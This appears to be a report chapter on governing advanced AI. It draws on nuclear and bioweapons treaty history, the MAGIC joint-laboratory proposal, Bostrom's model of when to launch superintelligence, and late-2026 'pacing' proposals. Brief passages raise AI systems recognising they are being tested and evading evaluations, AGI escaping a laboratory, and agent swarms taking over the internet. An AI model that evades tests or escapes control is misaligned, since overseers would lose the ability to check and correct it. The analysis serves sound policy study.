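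The plan's weak point was the distinction between dangerous and safe work. The consultants admitted that the distinction was not sharp and would change, and they wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it. They also relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel, which they thought nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such denaturing isn't technically possible, though experts then believed it was. The Authority would therefore have handed out bomb material while believing it harmless. An AI authority could make a similar mistake about a model it released, and it couldn't recall the copies.

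### Who disarms first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with good connections in Congress, to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed their plan. His version returned most mining and refining to private industry, called for swift punishment of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and ruled out a Security Council veto on atomic matters. It also called for a survey of Soviet uranium resources as a first step.

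That survey would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have read the results and then abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their uranium supplies and the state of their research. The United States was asking them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue.

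Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Committees under the Security Council, where Moscow would keep its veto, would organise the exchange of scientific information and oversee compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to destroy them before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

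The science administrator Vannevar Bush had drafted an earlier American plan to avoid this problem by moving in steps. Countries would first share basic research, then accept inspections, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. But any order of steps favours one side or the other, and the two governments disagreed about how much each step was worth.

An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. Suppose the United States has to move its best models and 100,000 chips to a joint laboratory, and China has to declare every data centre. If the Americans go first, they give up part of their lead without knowing what China has hidden. If the Chinese go first, they show a rival how far behind they are and which sites to target. The two governments could trade smaller concessions, such as 5,000 chips for inspections in one province, but they would still have to agree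 on how much each concession is worth.

In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, was much weaker than the Authority Baruch had proposed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be less feasible than limited, targeted enforcement.

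Baruch's plan was harsher than the one he inherited, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. By the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Stalin would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to his country's existence. Zaidi and Dafoe also think AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons in several ways. Private companies develop it, the knowledge is widely public, and the economy already depends on it. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack gains little from more, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

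Some conditions are better now, since the great powers know far more about each other than they did in Stalin's time. One failure also doesn't show that every such plan will fail. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, surprised many people by formally offering to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a sudden, frightening technology can turn a radical idea into official policy, though the support may not last.

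### A research exception that hid a weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention lets countries do the dangerous work themselves and relies on their promises, an approach that Oppenheimer's panel had rejected for atomic energy. Members may develop, produce or keep germs and toxins only of types and in quantities that they can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, although the same strain, equipment and staff could also produce a weapon.

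Some exception was unavoidable, because somebody has to handle a pathogen to develop a vaccine against it. But the negotiators provided no inspectors to check how states used the exception. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its bioweapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug research organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence doubted the story, but some respected Western scientists found it plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed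 one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst precedent for a research exception in an AI agreement. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to notice a large secret AI project, but the Soviet Union largely hid its enormous weapons programme for 15 years. A government could hide military AI work in a similar way by calling it alignment research. It might train a powerful model for a real experiment on how AI systems deceive people, show inspectors the genuine results, and then give a copy of the model to its army.

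Later attempts to add inspections to the convention failed. Negotiators worked on a system for six years until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that visits would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. That year, journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how to defend against it. American officials considered this legal, but a government preparing an attack could have built much the same device and given the same explanation.

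The convention did make germ weapons disreputable, and few governments are known to have pursued them since. An AI treaty would also be easier to enforce in one respect, because large training runs need thousands of chips, whereas a dangerous culture fits in a vial. A treaty can limit the size of these runs, and inspectors can check size without guessing at anyone's purpose. But if a national laboratory may exceed the limit for safety research, inspectors have to judge purposes again. If only an international laboratory may exceed it, they can treat any other run above the limit as a violation, as the 1946 consultants intended for uranium mines. Inspectors would still find smaller experiments and research into better methods as hard to judge as a vaccine laboratory.

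### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a multinational laboratory that alone could develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid anyone else to train a model above a set amount of compute. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI's draft also uses. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement.

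The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, and redesign them so that people could understand them and predict their limits. If the researchers could prove a redesigned model safe, they would build a slightly more capable one. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as systems for finding new medicines. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would share the profits.

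MAGIC therefore combines a halt for everyone outside the laboratory with a controlled slowdown inside it. In practice, it might halt everyone, because the laboratory could get stuck at its first step for decades. Nobody can prove that a model like GPT-4 is safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence yet for the safer designs they hope to use. The laboratory would also have to decide what to do with the much stronger models that companies have built since 2023. Ignoring them would leave its own research far behind, but taking them over would mean starting with systems it could not prove safe.

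*Taking control* (2023) proposes the same laboratory along with a global cap on compute, and would let innovation proceed once world leaders and experts had judged it safe. Miotti also co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), which combines a joint laboratory with a 20-year ban on superintelligence. By 2026 Miotti, who helped originate the idea of the laboratory, was calling for a ban without a global regulator, so the laboratory was no longer central to his proposal.

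People often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", but they also use the phrase for very different projects. In February 2025 the European Commission applied it to a plan to give European scientists and companies enough chips to train very large models. That plan would speed up AI development, whereas MAGIC would stop it everywhere except in its own laboratory.

CERN is also a misleading model for how open an AI laboratory could be. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) forbids CERN to work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. An AI laboratory could hardly promise either, since armies would want almost anything it invented and some results would be too dangerous to publish. The laboratory's founders would learn more from how CERN raises money than from its rules on openness.

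### How members could pay

CERN charges its members according to their national income. If a country's average income over the latest three years with statistics is *Y*ᵢ, its share of the budget is

*s*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ / (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ).

The measure is net national income at factor cost, which is national income minus indirect taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines, plus subsidies. The governing council revises the shares every three years. In 2026 Germany pays about 20.4% and France about 13.0%, or 160 million Swiss francs, while Estonia pays 0.17%, or 2 million. These figures imply a total of about 1.23 billion francs.

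The council can cap what any member pays and charge poorer members less. Countries that join late contribute towards what the others have already built. Each member has one vote, however much it pays, but loses it if it falls too far behind on payments.

The example below shows what a cap would do at a hypothetical AI laboratory with a budget of $30 billion a year. The incomes are invented round numbers, and the uncapped members pay the difference.

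| Members | National income | Share of income | Payment without a cap | Payment with a 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $24 trillion | 40% | $12 billion | $7.5 billion |
| China | $15 trillion | 25% | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| All others | $21 trillion | 35% | $10.5 billion | $15 billion |

With the cap, the two rivals pay the same, which could make equal control easier for them to accept. But the other members pay 43% more, and they would probably want a larger say in return.

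Even $30 billion is small beside what companies spend. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, expect this year's investment in AI to exceed the output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. If companies could go on training stronger models, the laboratory would soon be studying obsolete ones. The moratorium would save members a great deal of money because their laboratory wouldn't have to compete with those companies.

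### One laboratory or many teams

Members could also pay the same money into a common fund, from which an independent panel would award grants to teams in many countries. The main advantage is the variety of approaches. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of finding a good solution. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single laboratory that put all its staff on one approach might have a 30% chance, and the whole effort would fail if its director had chosen the wrong approach.

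The risk of theft is a reason to use a single laboratory. If each site has a 1% chance a year of having its dangerous model stolen, the chance of at least one theft over ten years is about 10% with one site and 63% with ten. The benefit of having different teams is also smaller than it looks, because teams that read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes.

The fund is therefore better suited to theory and experiments on existing models, and a closed laboratory to work on stronger ones. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for such a mixture. They concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress, and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They also mention a "compute bank" that outside researchers could use remotely while its operators monitored what they ran.

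A fund would be much easier to start, because a few countries could set one up without any moratorium, but it would not restrain companies from building stronger models in the meantime. Governments also like their contributions to be spent at home. The European Space Agency has long awarded contracts in each member state roughly in proportion to what that state pays, and a safety fund run this way would have to support some weak teams while turning down better ones elsewhere.

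### What rivals could study together

A common programme also needs topics that rivals can safely work on together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four dangers. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help one rival catch up with the other. It could also expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to deliberately cause harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software. The paper then assesses four kinds of work against these dangers.

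| Area | Work that rivals might share | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn how a site protects itself, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting model weights | Governments write rules that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Open software for testing models | A partner uses shared chips to train a dangerous model |
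| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Methods that reveal a model's full abilities may also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues think verification and protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. An inspector can confirm a claim about a training run without learning how to train a better model. Evaluators, however, look for the most a model can do, which can reveal ways to improve it. For example, they found that many models did better when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built that instruction into some products. A joint test of AI hacking could also require a country to describe the weaknesses in its own power grid.

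Narrow cooperation has encouraging precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid accidental war, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Scientists already cooperate much more than their governments do. Since 2017, Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American work on AI safety, although most American papers have no foreign authors.

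The Singapore Consensus extends this cooperation to a shared research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. The 2026 edition drew on 13 countries, and its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei, Alibaba and several Chinese universities. Bengio and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about air safety. Their priorities for loss of control include:

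- tests that still work when a model knows somebody is testing it
- ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI
- keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable
- hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets

They are more optimistic about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues, since they include some risk tests among the areas of mutual interest. The two views are compatible if rivals agree on what to measure and how to report it, but each conducts its most sensitive tests at home.

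Agreement among scientists doesn't bind their governments. New research is also only part of what AI safety lacks. Bengio and colleagues say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed. A joint laboratory could develop better warning systems, but someone would still have to make companies use them.

The research topics that rivals can most easily share are quite different from the work MAGIC would do. Its staff would build and study powerful models together, which involves all four dangers at once. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared research cluster, but note that ITER, an international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. Governments could start with verification, since any agreement would need it. Working on it together would show whether their scientists could cooperate before anyone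 had to share a dangerous model.

### Could the authority itself become the danger?

A laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would hold enormous power, and so would anyone who took control of it. Supporters of such a laboratory reply that a handful of American companies already hold much of this power and answer to far fewer people. But those companies can check one another, while a single laboratory would have no rival able to build a defence against it.

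Its members could limit the danger with rules like those of CERN, where staff may not take instructions from any government and the council can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. They could also divide the controls, so that a laboratory in Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest as a site, might need codes from five of seven member states to start a large training run. Voting rules would be harder to settle. Neither the United States nor China would accept one vote per country, since small countries could outvote the two of them together, but giving each of them a veto could let them run the laboratory largely for themselves.

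The laboratory would also be a prime target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues say that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. Most Americans didn't know about the project, but Stalin did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy.

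Secrecy can also fail through carelessness. In August 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved an official account of it, partly to show scientists what they could safely discuss. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves later removed a reference to an unexpected problem with the reactors, and Soviet readers noticed the change when they compared the two editions.

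One building would still be easier to guard than ten companies. A moratorium would also help by keeping chips from thieves, but departing researchers could take methods with them. MAGIC's staff would sign contracts forbidding similar work after they left, but only the Chinese government could enforce one against a researcher who had gone home to Beijing.

The laboratory might also drift from making AI safe to making it powerful. Safety work can raise capabilities by accident, and Hausenloy and colleagues give an example from their own plan. If researchers learned to get the same performance from smaller opaque models, somebody could apply the method to the largest models and make them far stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting all research before sharing it, even with member states.

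Financial pressure would push in the same direction. MAGIC attracts members by promising them medicines and, eventually, a share in the automation of much of the economy. A finance minister whose country has paid $7.5 billion a year for six years will want some of those benefits, and the director can deliver them sooner by approving a stronger model.

An independent body, with a budget that didn't depend on the laboratory's success, could decide whether each new model was safe enough to build. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the private nuclear industry from 1954 until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a new agency. An AI laboratory would need a separate regulator from the start, because there might not be 20 years to discover the problem with combining the two roles.

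## Bostrom's model of how long to wait

An independent regulator at a world laboratory would have to decide how safe a superintelligence must be before anyone may switch it on, and how long to wait to reach that level of safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience, tries to calculate when it would be best to launch one if only the people alive today mattered.

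Waiting is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares building one to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he prefers to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette. The patient might die in surgery, but will die fairly soon without it. Waiting for a better surgeon could help, but the patient might have a heart attack first.

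In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only existing people, an approach philosophers call "person-affecting". He leaves future generations for later work and sets aside stranger possibilities, such as that the world is a computer simulation. In the discussion under the paper's online version, he says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a sensible position.

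### Launch now or never

In the simplest version of the model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

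If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. At a 20% risk, for example, launching gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years, against 40 without it.

One commenter pointed out that the formula gives the same result if the launch is certain to kill 97% of people and the other 3% get the long lives, which almost anyone would call monstrous. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, and that the simple version ignores fairness, among other things.

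### When waiting lowers the risk

An agreement to delay makes sense if researchers can use the time to make a launch safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a constant fraction *g* each year. If it starts at *p*, then after *t* years it is

*P*(*t*) = *p* × (1 − *g*)^*t*,

and a person alive today can expect to live another

*E*(*t*) = 40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) × 1,400 years.

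The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance of living until then | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 |
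| After 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| After 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| After 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 |
| After 40 years | 0.7% | 37% | 537 |

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is 9.4 years. A 30-year halt would make the launch far safer, but it would leave the average person worse off than a launch today, because more than half of the people now alive would die before it ended. Unlike in the earlier break-even between speed and accidents, delay does harm in this model even if the agreement holds perfectly.

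Bostrom's solution amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) is the rate at which research lowers the risk. Beyond that point, another year of waiting leads to more deaths, on average, than the extra safety prevents. The starting risk isn't in the rule, so it affects only how long it takes to reach that point.

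| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

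The waiting times in this table are Bostrom's, except that 31.4 years replaces his 14.3, a misprint found by a commenter who reran the model. In the model, it is best to launch early if research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting gains too little. Delays are longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

These figures probably overstate the harm of a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population per year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die several decades from now. If the death rate were 1%, the best delay in the example would be about 17 years instead of nine.

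### How much a distant year is worth

Most people care less about a year of life in the 31st century than about next year, so Bostrom applies a discount rate, which makes each year count for slightly less than the one before. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%.

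Discounting therefore makes it best to wait longer. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

Life might also be better after a successful launch, which favours launching sooner. If each year were twice as good as a year now, the best delay of 11.3 years would fall to 6.7, and the one of 29 years would fall to zero. Nobody can check how good life with a superintelligence would be, yet when research is slow, this guess can change the best delay by decades. When research halves the risk every year, the best delay stays between three and four years in all these cases.

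Bostrom also considers people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Using a typical figure for this caution from health economics, he finds that the best delay in the same example is 8.4 years, with a risk of about 21% at launch. Most governments would not license a power station at that risk, but launching AGI could lead to a cure for old age.

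### The old, the sick and the poor

The best date depends on how much longer a person can expect to live. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under the undiscounted rule, somebody who can expect ten more years should want to wait about four months, while somebody who can expect 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years.

Many moral theories give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, since sick and old people can't wait long and people with hard lives have less to lose. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger.

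One might object that a person of 70 has had a full life and that the young should come first, which would justify a much longer wait. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are so often ill and lonely. Even so, many want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

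A commenter objected, more practically, that everyone in the model gets the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatments, average life expectancy would hardly change, and everyone else would have taken the risk for nothing. Concern for the poor therefore supports an early launch only if someone can guarantee them a share of the benefits.

### Quickly to AGI, then a short pause

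The model so far assumes that research lowers the risk at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks progress would be fastest just after developers have built an AGI and before they deploy it widely. Until the AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it does, they could test it in a closed environment, raise its abilities slowly while watching for failures, and use it to speed up their own work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade once researchers have solved the easier problems.

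| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after AGI | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | No limit | 2% |

If AGI is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year in the slower stages, the best pause after AGI arrives is nine months for a starting risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50%, and five years for 95%. Bostrom then lets people also choose how quickly AGI arrives. At a starting risk of 50%, the best choice is to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, but at 80%, building it sooner no longer helps.

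Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An agreement that followed it would save most of the delay for when the most useful research becomes possible, much as *AI 2040* pauses AI at the level of top experts. MIRI would stop much earlier, when Bostrom expects a year of research to achieve less.

The short pause follows largely from the timetable he assumes for safety research. In his model, research removes about 48% of the remaining risk in the first 16 months after AGI, but only 23% of what is left over the next five years, at 5% a year. Many of the best pauses in his tables last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when one assumed stage ends and a slower one begins. The experiments of 2026 suggest that AI systems can quickly reduce faults that researchers already know how to measure, but they are weak evidence for rapid progress on faults researchers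 can't measure.

The model also places all the danger from AI at the moment of launch, so it assumes an AGI can stay in a laboratory for years without escaping or being stolen by spies. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt this. Bostrom partly allows for such dangers by doubling the death rate once AGI exists. With that change, the best pause falls from 6.3 years to 2.6 if AGI is already here and the starting risk is 80%. These dangers are also a reason not to hurry to build AGI, but the calculation can't capture that because it fixes the date when AGI arrives.

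### Letting test results decide

Researchers might also learn during the pause how dangerous their system is. Bostrom adds a series of tests to the model, and the system's chance of failing each one equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system passes tests and later if it fails them, instead of choosing a date in advance.

If AGI is five years away and progress is 10% a year in the slower stages, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI is already here, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on average in both cases. This supports an agreement that sets a condition for resuming instead of a fixed date, provided that governments act on bad test results.

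The tests are weak, because a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. A real test might be even weaker if the system recognised that it was being tested.

### How a pause could go wrong

Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and Bostrom says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. An attempt to delay could leave the world worse off than no attempt. He gives a long list of ways this might happen, including:

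- Governments pause too early, gain little from it, and find the public unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Companies spend their time on paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers.
- Development moves to secret projects, less careful countries or the armed forces.
- An overhang of chips and methods builds up.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, or its enforcers become a tyranny.

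Bostrom most favours a pause by a single developer that is ahead of its rivals, because it needs no new authority and ends on its own when they catch up. But he notes that the leaders are at most a few months ahead. An international ban with good inspections could keep militaries from taking over the work, but it would be more likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue. He seems more comfortable with a limited deal in which the United States and China stop large training runs for a set time while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

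He also describes how a delay could go on forever without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group will prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks this is more likely if an international body has broad discretion over timing, as the council in MIRI's draft would.

A supporter of a pause objected that much of this list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and methods. This is a fair answer to some of the items, but it assumes governments would write and enforce a much better agreement than they usually do.

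### If the benefits are smaller

Much of the case for haste depends on the 1,400-year life expectancy. By Bostrom's figures, if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 33%. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, his formula would then give a best delay of about 20 years instead of nine.

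Other ways of extending life would also mean that fewer people die during the wait. If a breakthrough cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, for example, Bostrom suggests it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today could still expect to see it. He doubts that weaker AI will lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials. But an agreement that halted general AI while allowing medical AI, as MIRI's draft does, would at least leave open the possibility of such advances.

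Several critics think Bostrom should have given such alternatives more attention. One suggested cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If it worked, people who died during the wait could still benefit later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen.

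The model also treats death as the worst outcome. One commenter thinks it more likely that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If so, a launch could lead to something worse than everyone's death, and the highest acceptable risk would be lower than any of these tables show.

### If the risk does not fall on schedule

When research makes no progress at all, the undiscounted model favours an immediate launch at any risk below 97%. The model treats the lack of progress as permanent, so it assigns no value to waiting for a breakthrough. MIRI would instead conclude that a field that has made no progress after ten years should not build an AGI it can't control.

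But alignment might improve in jumps. Suppose a launch today would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and the risk stays there for 30 years until somebody finds a solution that cuts it to 5%. Launching today gives 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 expected years. Waiting gives about 21 years before the launch and 0.47 × 0.95 × 1,400, or about 628, after it, for a total of 649. So on Bostrom's other assumptions, a 30-year halt can be much better even for people who care only about themselves, if they are as pessimistic as MIRI about launching today and fairly hopeful about research.

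An agreement's designers would not know in advance whether the risk would decline steadily, drop suddenly after a breakthrough, or do neither. They also couldn't measure the current risk, and serious estimates of it run from under 1% to over 95%. The model shows which of these beliefs would justify a delay of two years and which would justify 30, but it can't establish which belief is right.

### The people who are not born yet

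Bostrom once made the best-known argument for the opposite priority, in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. It starts from the number of happy lives that advanced technology could one day support across the reachable universe. Every year of delay loses an enormous number of those lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A utilitarian should therefore worry much more about making technology safe than about making it soon.

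The two papers are compatible because they count different people. The 2003 argument still doesn't favour waiting forever, since something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs a superintelligence against such background dangers, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors would accept more.

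The same launch rule gives a much longer wait if the aim is only that humanity survives. In that case, *m*₀ becomes the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and *m*₁ is zero. With an invented background risk of 0.1% a year, and an AI risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 38 years, when the AI risk reaches about 0.9%. For people who count only themselves, it is after nine years.

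Even a little concern for later generations lengthens the delay. The commenter who found the misprint assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, this assumption lengthens the delay from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live another 1,008 years. Every launch date in Bostrom's first table of delays became at least four years later.

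Participants in the discussion disagree about whether people care that much. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the person-affecting view to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had held it, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. Another participant cited falling birth rates and a survey in which respondents did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. But people can care less about the distant future than about next year and still not want to risk human extinction.

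People alive today also have wishes that life-years don't measure. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, mentioned wanting one's children to be happy and wanting the world not to end. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out, because people who want more time for their grandchildren's sake also have parents who don't have time to wait.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a longer reply, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's attitude reckless and says he has nightmares about policymakers taking it literally. He blames Bostrom for publishing the case for speed while leaving the discussion of future generations for a later paper. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

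Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. Heart patients choose whether to have surgery, but a launch would impose its risks on everyone at once. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and would accept the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The closest proposed condition for ending a halt is the October 2025 statement's requirement of strong public support.

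## The pacing proposals and government talks of late 2026

In late 2026, people at the companies that build advanced AI made most of the concrete proposals for slowing it, an idea they call "pacing the frontier". Nobody has asked the world's population to agree to a launch date for AGI, and governments have so far agreed to very little.

In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted tools for slowing down automated AI development but did not ask anyone to use them. Plan A estimates that one such tool, equipment for monitoring chips, is one or two years away, so a government that waited for an emergency to start building it would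 be too late.

The letter set off a debate, described by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, over when a slowdown would be wise and whether to prepare for one. News of the break-in at Hugging Face came during this debate, and many people became much more alarmed.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack could happen again with stronger agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

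Amodei would not stop training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, since some forms of coordination between rivals raise legal problems.
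- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and OpenAI soon promised to match it.

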